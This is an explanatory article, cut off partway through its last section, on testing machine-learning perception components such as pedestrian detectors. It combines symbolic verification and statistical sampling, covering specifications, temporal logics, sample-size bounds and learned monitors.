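# Combining symbolic and statistical methods to test machine-learning and computer-vision components

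## What symbolic and statistical methods can each show about a learned component

A perception component is the part of a system that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into estimates or labels. In cars, drones and robots it is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers fitted to example images during training. Engineers did not write its rules, so they cannot check it by reading them and need other evidence that it works. Symbolic methods reason over formulas or sets that stand for many inputs at once. Statistical methods run the component on sampled inputs and infer a probability with a stated confidence. The two support different conclusions, and much of the research on testing learned components tries to combine them.

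### A pedestrian detector and its inputs

One example of a learned component is the neural network in a car's pedestrian automatic emergency braking system. About thirty times a second, the network receives an image from a camera behind the windscreen and marks any pedestrians in it. A controller applies the brakes when one of them is in the car's path. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a rule in 2024 that makes these systems standard on cars and light trucks by September 2029, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) says carmakers are uncertain whether, when and in what form the rule will take effect.

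In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crosswalk at night. They tested 24 combinations of crossing side (near or far), street lighting (three levels) and clothing (four outfits), plus two conditions with high beams. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the mannequin wore black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers to recognise a person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken the figure into segments. Two of the three systems also used radar, so a collision does not necessarily mean that the camera network failed. In tests by the motoring organisation AAA, high-visibility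 clothing sometimes improved avoidance at night and sometimes led to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

Clothing therefore matters, as do lighting and direction, and nobody knows the full list of factors. Ten factors with ten settings each make ten billion scenes, which would take a simulator 317 years to cover at one scene a second. The network receives pixels rather than these factors, and a colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels with 256 levels per colour can take 256^2,764,800 values, a number with more than six million digits. Nearly all of those images are noise that no camera will record, but no formula separates the street scenes from the rest. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, use road scenes as their example of a setting too open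 for comprehensive rules about how the system should behave, so the difficulty starts with the specification.

### What a symbolic method establishes

A symbolic method needs a specification, which is a precise statement of required behaviour that a computer can check, and a mathematical description of the component under test. A toy pedestrian detector for a car illustrates the procedure. Let c be the pedestrian's contrast against the background and g the glare in the image, both between 0 and 1. The detector computes a score s = max(0, 2c − g), and the car brakes if s is at least 0.5. Many vision networks apply the same max(0, ·) operation in each unit.

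Suppose the specification is that s ≥ 0.5 for every c ≥ 0.5 and every g ≤ 0.6. To check it, an engineer uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, to search for c ≥ 0.5 and g ≤ 0.6 such that the score s = max(0, 2c − g) is below 0.5. The solver splits the max into two cases. It rules out the case where 2c − g is negative and the score is 0, because no permitted pair makes 2c − g negative. In the other case, it finds c = 0.5 and g = 0.6, which give a score of 0.4. This pair is a counterexample, a concrete input that violates the specification. If the engineer narrows the specification to g ≤ 0.5, 2c − g cannot fall below 0.5. The solver then reports that no solution exists, which proves that the specification holds for all of the infinitely many permitted pairs, something no amount of sampling could establish.

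Splitting on each max operation can double the number of cases, so a network with a thousand such units has up to 2^1000 cases. Solvers can discard many cases at once or replace the exact network with a cruder approximation, but they may still run out of time without an answer.

Model checking extends the idea to behaviour over time. The engineer describes the brake controller as a set of states with steps between them and writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for describing change over time. One such requirement is "whenever the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path, the brakes engage within 0.2 seconds". The model checker examines every state the controller can reach. For quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and position, reachability analysis computes a reachable set, which is guaranteed to contain every state the system can be in at a given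 time, under the model's assumptions.

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, the detector reports a pedestrian between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds after the person comes into view, and the brakes then immediately slow the car by 6 to 8 metres per second squared. The car stops between 9.9 and 15.8 metres from where it was when the pedestrian came into view, so a pedestrian 16 metres away is safe in every case that these assumptions allow. But the half-second limit is an assumption that the engineer wrote into the model, and it would have been false for the Honda and the Mazda approaching a mannequin in reflective strips. The proof would still be valid, but it would not apply to those cars in that situation.

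A proof also establishes only the property stated in its formula. A detector that returned s = 1 for every image would satisfy the toy specification, but it would make the car brake on empty roads.

### What a statistical method establishes

Statistical methods need no mathematical description of the network, only a way to run it. The tester chooses a probability distribution over inputs, called the test distribution, draws inputs from it, runs the detector on each and counts the failures. The detector normally gives the same output every time for the same image, so the randomness comes only from drawing the inputs. The resulting failure probability depends on both the detector and the test distribution.

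The toy detector's failure rate depends on the distribution of its inputs. When contrast c is uniform between 0.5 and 1 and glare g is uniform between 0 and 0.6, the detector fails on one input in 120. If glare never exceeds 0.5, it never fails. If contrast always lies between 0.5 and 0.52 and glare between 0.55 and 0.6, it fails every time. Likewise, the 59% that Kidd and Spivey measured depends on their mix of outfits and lighting. They also cut a condition short when a car's response repeated itself, and they sensibly ran no inferential statistics on the result.

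How many draws does a tester need? The cheapest plan accepts the detector only if it never fails. Suppose that the true failure probability were p or more. Then n independent draws would all pass with probability at most (1 − p)^n. The tester wants this to be no greater than δ, the accepted risk of being fooled, and solving (1 − p)^n ≤ δ gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 2,995 passes with no failures to support a failure rate below 0.001 at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only 4,603 passes, but lowering the bound to one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million. The draws must also be independent, so the formula does not apply to 2,995 consecutive video frames, which at thirty images a second cover only a hundred seconds and perhaps a single pedestrian.

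The number of failures a test plan tolerates must be fixed before sampling begins. A plan that tolerates no failures needs 2,995 draws, while one that tolerates a single failure needs about 4,740 to support the same conclusion. If testers start with the first plan and switch to the second after seeing a failure, they will accept a detector whose true failure rate is one in a thousand about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

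Often the tester wants an estimate of the rate itself. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the observed failure rate differs from the true one by ε or more: it is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this no greater than δ gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

which for ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence comes to 18,445 runs, whatever the true rate. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, who give this derivation, regard the figure as wasteful. An older construction, the Clopper-Pearson interval, works from the exact distribution of the number of failures and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee. Neither number is much use for rare failures, because "0.001, give or take 0.01" tells a brake engineer very little. Shrinking ε to 0.001 multiplies the Hoeffding figure by a hundred.

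The "95%" means that if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of their intervals should contain the true value. Budde and colleagues call the share that actually do the coverage. They found that the coverage of common textbook intervals falls short of the stated level, especially when the method assumes that the average of the samples follows a bell curve. On a small model whose average depended on a rare, large outcome, such a 95% interval contained the true value only about 39% of the time. Of the ten tools they surveyed that estimate a probability to a precision fixed in advance, only two used a provably sound method by default.

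Even a sound statistical test can't show whether a detector will work on a particular input. If one pedestrian in 2,000 wears reflective strips, and the detector misses all of these pedestrians but no others, its failure rate is 0.0005. It would pass the 2,995-draw test about 22% of the time, and the conclusion that its failure rate is below 0.001 would be correct, but it would still miss every road worker wearing the strips.

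### Side by side, and joined in one test

| | Symbolic method | Statistical method |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | A specification and a mathematical model of the component or system | A component that runs, a way to judge each output, and a test distribution |
| Concludes | The specification holds in every case of the model, or here is a counterexample, or no answer | The failure probability lies below a bound, or inside an interval, at a stated confidence |
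| For one new input | A guarantee, if the input lies within the modelled set | No guarantee |
| Goes wrong when | The model leaves out something real, the formula leaves out a requirement, or the problem is too large | The distribution differs from real use, the draws depend on one another, or the interval has less coverage than its label |

A combined test gives each method the work it does well. It has five parts, and the pedestrian detector can illustrate all of them.

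1. The specification is symbolic: for instance, the detector must report any pedestrian in the car's path within 30 metres no later than 0.5 seconds after the person comes into view.
2. An input generator draws scenes from the test distribution. Formulas can help here too, by ruling out impossible scenes such as a pedestrian inside a wall.
3. Execution uses the real network, so the test needs no simplified model of it.
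4. A program compares each output with the specification and returns an automatic verdict. In a simulator it knows where the pedestrian stood, and thousands of runs need no human judge.
5. Statistical inference turns the count of verdicts into a bound or a decision.

A 2016 study of clustering code and a human detector paired solvers with hypothesis tests along these lines.

The statistical bound depends on the automatic verdict and even more on the input generator. If the verdict misses a fifth of the real failures, 2,995 passes support a bound of 0.00125 instead of 0.001. Some testers replace random draws with falsification, a guided search for counterexamples, which usually finds failures sooner. The inputs then no longer follow the test distribution, so the share that fails does not estimate any rate, and finding no failures proves nothing by itself. According to Wiesbrock and Großmann,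 a test result can be read as a statement about safe operation only if the test cases cover all possible street images, reflect how often real scenes occur, and are numerous enough for a valid statistical statement. The sample-size formulas address only the last condition.

### Where the combination came from

Computer scientists worked out this division of labour well before neural networks became the standard method for perception. They wanted to verify systems with random behaviour, such as queues and telephone exchanges, against formulas that include a probability. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that the usual approach numerically computes or approximates the probability that a run satisfies the formula. This approach needs a full model of the system, and for complicated systems it is too slow or no algorithm exists.

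In 2002, Younes and Simmons proposed simulating a system and testing a hypothesis about it in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. Their procedure requires only that the system can produce sample runs. This was the origin of statistical model checking, which uses a finite number of sampled runs to estimate or test the probability that a system satisfies a formal specification. Younes's talk on the method, *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems*, used the example of a hungry stork hunting frogs, where the property was that the stork eats its fill within 180 seconds with probability at least 0.7. A requirement for a pedestrian detector can take the same form, with a minimum probability that it detects a pedestrian within a time limit.

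The user sets a threshold θ for the probability that a run satisfies the formula, and bounds the probability of rejecting a requirement that holds (α) and of accepting one that does not (β). The user also sets a margin d, because no finite sample can separate a probability just above θ from one just below it. Either answer is acceptable between θ − d and θ + d. Younes and Simmons then use a test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. After each run, the program calculates how likely the results so far would be if the true probability were θ − d, and divides this by how likely they would be if it were θ + d. It rejects the requirement if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α, accepts it if the ratio is at most β/(1 − α), and otherwise continues to another run.

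With θ = 0.999, d = 0.0005 and both error bounds at 5%, the test ends in acceptance after 2,942 passes with no failures. Each failure triples the likelihood ratio, and about 1,100 further passes are needed to offset it. Three failures at the very start lead to rejection. In this test, the tester may continue after a failure because the thresholds already allow for it.

Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004), in *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, objected that many real systems, such as a large network of machines already in service, can be observed but not run on demand. Their algorithm therefore works on a fixed collection of observed runs. It returns either "don't know" or a verdict with a p-value, which bounds the probability of reaching that verdict if it were wrong. The analyst cannot choose the level of confidence beforehand. Younes replied in *Probabilistic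 Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* with another algorithm for such systems, but added that anyone who can simulate the system is better off with the 2002 procedure, which gives full control over the probability of a wrong result. Testers of a pedestrian detector face both situations, since a simulator can supply as many new scenes as they need, but a fleet's recorded journeys contain only the pedestrians who happened to be there.

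### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The standards bodies ISO and IEC draw a similar distinction in their series on the robustness of neural networks, where robustness means the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Part 1, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), sorts the methods into three groups. An evaluator uses statistical methods to check whether a measured property reaches a target threshold, and formal methods, called symbolic methods here, to check whether a property is provable over the whole domain of use. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement to show how far a property holds in the scenario under test. Their results may not be reproducible, because they can include subjective assessment. The report treats the three groups as complementary, each giving a partial indication of robustness.

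Part 2, on formal methods, became an International Standard in August 2023. According to the summary of ISO/IEC (2023), formal methods can produce a mathematical proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Part 3, on statistical methods, which Part 1 describes as the most common, is still a draft. ISO/IEC list it as under development with voting closed, and the Serbian catalogue entry for the draft dates that stage to 28 April 2026.

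The December 2025 text of Part 3, by ISO/IEC (2025), requires evaluators to fix their thresholds before the assessment and to use data representative of the domain. It describes sampling-based estimates of failure probability as "not sound", though able to explore the entire input space and to provide counterexamples. ISO and IEC call a method sound if it gives a guarantee about the property itself, whereas Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if its intervals have their claimed coverage. Many sampling methods are sound in the second sense. The phrase "explore the entire input space" somewhat overstates what sampling does, because sampling can reach any region with nonzero probability under the test distribution but visits only finitely many points.

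The draft is more cautious about sequences, such as a drive in which each detection affects what the camera records next. It recommends statistical methods only where the output space is small enough and the sequences are numerous enough to cover it, because a sample may miss some sequences that end in a forbidden state. This advice suits a tester who hopes to find every bad sequence, but it is too strict for one who wants to bound how often bad sequences occur. Neither sample-size formula depends on the size of the space, so 2,995 independent drives without a failure support the same bound as 2,995 independent images without a failure, with each bound applying to the distribution that produced the sample.

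## Writing down what a perception component should do

A proof shows that a component meets its specification, and a statistical test measures how often it fails to, so both need a specification. Engineers can specify a brake controller in terms of speeds and times, but to specify the camera network that feeds it, they first have to define "pedestrian".

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, assumes that developers can fully specify what each safety-related software component must do. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed the standard's software requirements and concluded that learned perception violates this assumption. By their estimate, only about half of the standard's verification and testing methods still apply without a specification, even if engineers can understand the component's inner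 workings. A set of training images cannot replace the specification, because it covers finitely many cases and may not represent the rest.

### A definition of "pedestrian" and the grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki try out a definition in first-order logic, a formal language with variables, properties and quantifiers such as "there exists" (∃). In English, their condition is that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and standing, is a pedestrian. For an image I, they write it as

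Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′.

The image must show an object with parts l and l′ that are legs, a part t that is a torso, and so on. The last two clauses prevent one leg or one arm from counting twice. The formula is looser than the English description. It doesn't require the body to stand, and *Connected* leaves out the head h, so a head lying beside a headless body would satisfy the formula.

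Salay and Czarnecki offer the condition as sufficient, meaning that whatever satisfies it is very likely a pedestrian. It is not necessary, because it leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind another object. Their example of a necessary condition is being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, which rules out a lorry but not a dustbin. If an object meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, the specification permits the component to classify it as a pedestrian or not. A mannequin also satisfies the formula, and whether a car should brake for it depends on context. The car should brake for the mannequin on Kidd and Spivey's crosswalk but not for one in a shop window.

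More clauses could repair these gaps, but they would not help a computer evaluate the formula. The camera supplies an array of pixels, so checking *Leg(l)* requires a definition of a leg in terms of pixels. Nobody has one, for the same reason that nobody has one for a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. The formula defines a pedestrian using four other concepts that they cannot specify either.

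They suggest replacing the logic with a representation closer to images, such as a wire-frame figure with movable parts that a program can fit to the pixels. Developers still train such a figure partly from examples, so the definition again depends on data. Another option is a stronger requirement that is easier to define, such as "detect obstacles within 10 metres". This covers every pedestrian, and developers can check it with radar and laser sensors without defining a person. It is enough for a car that only has to avoid obstacles, but a car that can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles must also identify which is the person.

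### Requiring the same answer for a changed image

Testers can avoid the definition by comparing the detector's answers on two related images. Let F be the detector's answer, "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and let g be a change that should not matter. Salay and Czarnecki use the example of moving the content of the image one pixel to the right. The requirement is

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

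Software testers call a required relation between the outputs for related inputs a metamorphic relation. Suppose a detector F returns a box around a pedestrian in an image I, and g shifts the image. The box should move with the image, so the relation is F(g(I)) = g′(F(I)), where g′ moves the box. Nobody has to label the images, since the detector's output for the original image serves as the reference for its output for the altered one. Other choices of g add snow or change the lighting. Robustness, in the narrow sense used in many proofs about neural networks, is the case where g may alter the pixels in any way that stays below a small limit.

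A detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies F(g(I)) = F(I) for every g. Taken literally, the one-pixel relation allows only detectors that ignore the image. Suppose the image is 1,280 pixels wide and each move fills the empty column with black. After 1,280 moves, every image is entirely black. The answer must not change at any step, so the detector must give every image the same answer as a black one. Moving an image by a thousand pixels should change the answer even though moving it by three should not, and the same is true of adding a lot of snow rather than a little. The relation therefore needs a limit on the amount of change, which cannot be derived from logic.

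### Taking the limit from people

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured the limit in experiments. They first needed a common scale for different kinds of change, because brightening a photograph helps the viewer if it is dark but not if it is pale. Their scale, Δv, is 1 minus an existing measure of how much visual information survives the change. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.

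About 2,000 participants, recruited online, saw images for a fifth of a second each and had to choose between "car" and "not a car". The researchers applied eight transformations: colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise. For each one they took 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and had five people judge every image, which gave 80,000 answers. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph. For each transformation, Hu and colleagues then estimated the value t of Δv at which people's accuracy fell significantly. The requirement on the machine is

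accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t ≥ accuracy on the originals.

People tolerated a lot of defocus blur (t = 0.98) and frost (0.84) but much less colour jitter (0.48). On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny, coarse images, the limit for frost was 0.61, so the limits apply only to the kind of image the researchers used to measure them. A second requirement compares the machine's answers before and after the change and needs no labels.

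None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, but the test is strict. A model passes only if its measured loss of accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less, so a model that lost no accuracy would pass just 5% of the time. For ResNet50, a widely used network, the measured loss under random noise was 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061, which is compatible with no loss. No ImageNet model lost much more than half a percentage point under any transformation. The evidence against some of the CIFAR-10 models is stronger. Under contrast changes, the accuracy of one of them, RLAT, fell from 99.4% to 91.3%. The method also ranked models differently from an existing benchmark, which placed RLAT first of seven under JPEG compression. RLAT came fifth when the test images covered the range that people tolerate.

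The requirement concerns average accuracy, so a model can meet it and still miss cars that every participant saw. It also covers only changes that somebody has programmed. By the principle in the paper's title, the cars that did not slow in Kidd and Spivey's tests with reflective strips failed, but the eight transformations would not have revealed that failure because none of them adds strips to a coat. Hu and colleagues also left out hazards that involve time, because altering a single image cannot represent them.

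### Temporal logic over the detector's output

Requirements for video can be written without labels or participants, because a person who exists in one frame still exists in the next. Ordinary temporal logics for control systems are awkward for this purpose because they describe a fixed set of signals, such as speed and distance, whereas the number of objects in view keeps changing. Timed Quality Temporal Logic therefore adds quantifiers over the objects in a frame, and variables that store the time at which an object was in view. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which adds geometry, such as the overlap of two boxes. Both logics avoid the grounding problem by referring to the class labels, boxes and confidence values that the detector outputs rather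 than to pixels.

One of their requirements is that a newly detected object must still be there in the next two frames, if those frames fall within one second. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

□ ∀a@x. ( new(a) ⇒ □ ( (seconds since x ≤ 1 ∧ frames since x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃b. b = a ) ).

The box □ means "always", and x stores the moment when the formula picks out object a. *New(a)* holds if no object in the previous frame had the same identity number as a, and b = a means that an object b in the current frame has that number.

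Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the formula against the output of a detector called SqueezeDet on a short clip from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The table lists the left and right edges of the boxes, in pixels, for the first five frames, which are 0.04 seconds apart.

| Frame | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Object 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car, 58–220 | cyclist, 479–690 | pedestrian, 522–632 | pedestrian, 861–954 | – |
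| 1 | car, 61–217 | cyclist, 493–699 | pedestrian, 877–972 | – | – |
| 2 | car, 58–220 | pedestrian, 511–724 | pedestrian, 911–1001 | – | – |
| 3 | car, 56–216 | cyclist, 493–705 | pedestrian, 541–649 | car, 926–1004 | pedestrian, 938–998 |
| 4 | car, 53–217 | pedestrian, 551–658 | – | – | – |

Frame 0 has no predecessor, so all four of its objects count as new. Objects 1, 2 and 3 are present in frames 1 and 2, as the formula requires. Object 4 is missing from frame 1, which violates the formula. In frame 3, objects 4 and 5 are new, and both are missing from frame 4. The formula is therefore false for this log.

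The positions of the boxes lead to a different diagnosis. The pedestrian at 861–954 was still detected in frame 1, as object 3, at 877–972. The box that vanished was the old object 3, at 522–632. It lay entirely inside the cyclist's box, so SqueezeDet had probably reported the rider twice, and dropping the duplicate was an improvement. The pedestrian on the right did not disappear until frame 4. Hekmatnejad and colleagues take the image to be 1,100 pixels wide, and the box was moving too slowly to leave it within one frame. If each object had kept its number from frame to frame, the formula would still have been false, because of the duplicate rider and the "car" that SqueezeDet placed over the pedestrian only in frame 3. But it would not have caught the pedestrian's disappearance, because it checks only the first three frames in which an object appears.

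Hekmatnejad and colleagues added the identity numbers by hand and acknowledge that some numbers do not stay with the same object. Their formulas generally assume a tracker that numbers objects correctly. Without one, a tester can match boxes that overlap from frame to frame, which makes the formulas longer and the results more conservative.

The persistence formula also does not check the label, so it does not catch object 2 switching between cyclist and pedestrian. Another formula in the paper forbids such switches. Label switches matter because a planner predicts an object's path partly from its type. Before an Uber test car fatally struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its sensors detected her, but its software did not settle on one label and could not predict her path.

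Testers can also relax a formula until the detector passes. Arizona State University's patent document *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* gives a formula that requires a cyclist to remain a cyclist for five frames, or else a pedestrian to appear within 40 pixels, with confidence above 0.6 in either case. The example video satisfies this version. The allowance is reasonable if the system treats cyclists and pedestrians alike, but unsafe if it expects them to move differently. Testers should decide on such allowances before they see the data, just as they should for the number of failures a statistical test tolerates.

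### What these logics found

*Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, by Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, applies Timed Quality Temporal Logic to the object detectors SqueezeDet and YOLO. According to a 2019 account by USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of the researchers worked, the most common violations were missed or mislabelled objects, but the detectors also often reported objects that weren't there. In one case, a detector labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian because the cyclist was seen from behind and the tyre looked like a thin vertical line. The researchers found these errors without using human labels.

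A monitor can also check the formulas while a car is driving. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) required that any object detected with confidence above 0.8, away from the image edges, must have been in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. They monitored YOLO and a tracker in a driving simulator, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. They reported the monitor's speed but not the number of violations. With ten objects in view, a check took 0.54 milliseconds, far less than the 33 milliseconds between frames at thirty frames a second. But with five objects it took only 0.014 milliseconds, so doubling the number of objects multiplied the time by almost forty, and the monitor could be too slow at a crowded crossing.

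Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the same method to human labels. Under their formula, if an object disappears away from the edges of the image, another object must be hiding it. They used it to check which cars the KITTI annotators had marked as "largely occluded", and found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the check took under two seconds and flagged three frames. Developers score their detectors against these labels, so finding errors in them is useful even if the formula cannot determine which of two conflicting labels is right.

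A detector can satisfy all of these formulas and be useless. A detector that reports nothing satisfies them because it has no objects that could vanish, and so does one that consistently calls the same lamp post a pedestrian in every frame. A detector can also satisfy the persistence formula by continuing to report objects that it has lost. *Albireo* (2026) describes a video object detection system that does a mild form of this. When the detector briefly loses an object that is probably still visible, the system keeps the object in its output for up to two checks. In pilot runs with limits of five or eight frames, persistence improved, but outdated boxes stayed on screen and accuracy fell.

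### Specifying the whole car instead

In 2016, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry proposed leaving the perception component without a specification of its own and specifying the behaviour of the complete system. For automatic braking, the formula could be

□ (d > 0),

where d is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. On a test track or in a simulator, the tester knows where the pedestrian is and does not need to define one in pixels. Kidd and Spivey applied this kind of criterion when they counted collisions.

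A system-level formula also allows errors that do no harm. Suppose, as before, that a car travels at 40 km/h and brakes at 6 metres per second squared once the detector reports a pedestrian. If the pedestrian comes into view 30 metres ahead, the detector can miss the first 50 frames, or 1.7 seconds, and the car will still stop in time. If the pedestrian comes into view only 16 metres ahead, missing the first 16 frames leads to a collision. A persistence formula that sets the same limit on missed frames for both cases will either forbid harmless misses in the first or allow a collision in the second.

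The weakness of this approach is that a pass is evidence about only one combination of detector, brakes and speed, so engineers who change any of them have to test again. In the same example, the car with 30 metres to spare and 50 missed frames would hit the pedestrian at 50 km/h, even though the test at 40 km/h was a pass. When the car collides, the formula does not identify the component at fault. A parked car also satisfies the formula, so the specification needs a second clause requiring the car to make progress.

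Hekmatnejad and colleagues defend component-level requirements on practical grounds. Carmakers buy perception systems from suppliers, and the two need to agree on what the product must do. For example, they might require it to classify every object within range of the laser sensor, or every object at least a certain number of pixels across. Signal Temporal Logic, the usual logic for system-level requirements, cannot directly express either requirement.

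The two positions are compatible to some extent, because engineers can derive a requirement for the component from one for the system. In the braking example, "the car must not hit a pedestrian who appears 16 metres ahead" becomes "the detector must report the pedestrian within half a second", given the speed and the brakes. The derived requirement has a justification that "objects must persist for three frames" lacks. But its validity depends on the assumptions about the rest of the car, and it still leaves "pedestrian" undefined.

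### Letting a simulator define the pedestrian

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed a component-level specification that gives this word a precise meaning. A simulator takes a list of settings s, which includes the number and positions of the pedestrians, and turns it into an image g(s). The perception component p takes the image and has to recover the settings:

p(g(s)) = s for every s.

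A pedestrian is then whatever the simulator draws when its settings call for one. Since exact recovery is unrealistic, a weaker version allows an error of up to ε:

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every s.

A tester can also compare only the settings that matter, such as where the pedestrians are, and ignore decorative ones. Engineers would prove once that the perception component recovers the settings correctly. They would prove separately that the planner acts correctly on the recovered settings, and would repeat only this second proof for a country with different traffic rules.

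Girard-Satabin and colleagues want a proof because, in their view, tests can at best give statistical bounds on the absence of failures, and accidents are rare in an enormous space of situations. A proof over all settings would need no test distribution and would cover rare combinations that no tester thinks of, such as a white lorry against a bright sky.

The weaker version is still impossible to meet in some scenes. If a lorry completely hides a pedestrian, two settings that place the pedestrian at points 4 metres apart behind it produce the same image. The component gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong by at least 2 metres for one of them, and ε cannot be smaller than 2 metres. The specification has to exclude hidden pedestrians, which means defining how much of a person must be visible.

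A proof also requires the simulator to be expressed as logical formulas. Girard-Satabin and colleagues built a tool that translates neural networks into such formulas but left the translation of simulators to future work. Their example is a small network that takes black-and-white images as input and must signal a change of direction if there is a white pixel in the bottom half. Images of 9 by 9 pixels give 2^81 possible inputs, about 2.4 × 10^24, which is too many to test one by one. However, "a white pixel in the bottom half" is already defined in terms of pixels, so the example does not contain the difficulty that the framework is supposed to solve. In the abstract, they announce a formal verification of this network, but in the experiments section they defer the results to later versions of the paper.

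The specification is useful even without the proof. A tester can choose settings at random, render the images, run the component and compare its output with the settings. This tests the same formula statistically, and it requires a working simulator but not a translation of the simulator into logic. However, the test doesn't guarantee that the formula holds for every s, and its result once again depends on a test distribution. Both the proof and the test cover only simulated pedestrians, and the component may have learned to recognise the simulator's images rather than real people.

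### Learned checkers and their errors

Some work from 2026 accepts that people recognise concepts more easily than they define them, and lets a trained model do the recognising. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) replaces hand-written properties with example images. A pretrained vision network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar images close together. The basic statement of the logic is

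distance(current image, example images) ≤ ε,

where the distance is between embeddings, and temporal operators such as "always" combine these statements as usual. An engineer could supply pictures of people close to the camera instead of defining *Leg* and *Torso*. The formula is as exact as any other, but its meaning now depends on the network, the examples and the choice of ε.

*FVScore* (2026) goes further and states the requirement in English. It evaluates videos rather than detectors, but its rules resemble the persistence formulas. A prompt instructs a model to examine frames in order and look for objects that change identity or have parts that appear and disappear, while ignoring normal movement and objects that leave the picture. The model then scores each object between 0 and 1. Testers don't have to define or number objects, but what counts as a defect now depends on a model that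 has no specification either.

Such a checker also needs testing, and it may perform poorly. *TRIM* (2026) presents a learned monitor that uses a 3D object detector's internal activity to recognise the detector's errors. Its strongest version caught 80% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 50%. To catch 95%, it needed a false-alarm rate of 76%, and at 99% every version had a rate above 91%, which is little better than raising the alarm at random. If a tester used the 80% setting to judge 100,000 outputs, of which 100 were wrong, it would flag 80 of the errors along with about 50,000 correct outputs. A person would have to check all the flagged outputs to get a meaningful failure count.

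People can find a checker's false alarms by reviewing the images it flags, but this review doesn't reveal the failures it misses. If the checker learned from the same kind of images as the detector, both may fail on the same pedestrians, for example those in reflective strips. Estimating the miss rate therefore requires failures that people have identified independently. By the formula for tests without failures, a checker has to catch 299 out of 299 such cases to support a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If the detector fails on one image in a thousand, people would have to label about 300,000 images to find that many cases. Human labels can also be inconsistent, as they are in the KITTI sequences.

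## Decision procedures with hypothesis tests: clustering code and a human detector

Testers who cannot specify the correct output can still check whether two runs that should agree do. *Integrating Symbolic and Statistical Methods for Testing Intelligent Systems*, by Ramanathan, Pullum and colleagues, bases a search on this idea. A symbolic procedure proposes inputs, and a hypothesis test determines whether a small error changes the output by more than chance would. The researchers, who presented the work at DATE, a conference on electronic system design and testing, in 2016, tried it on k-means, a common program for grouping data, and on a human detector from OpenCV, a free computer-vision library.

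### Why bugs stay hidden in k-means

K-means divides a set of points into k groups. It starts from k positions called centroids, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its group, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to minimize the total squared distance between the points and their centroids. The program can get stuck in a grouping that is not the best because it only makes small improvements to the current one.

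K-means often starts from random cluster centres, so a correct program can give different answers on different runs. Musco, Yin and Neamtiu's *SmokeOut* ran k-means 30 times from random starts in each of six software toolkits. On a well-known set of flower measurements, five of the six produced scores between 0.41 and 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true species and 0 is the score expected from random grouping. A bug that lowered the score from 0.7 to 0.5 would look like an unlucky start.

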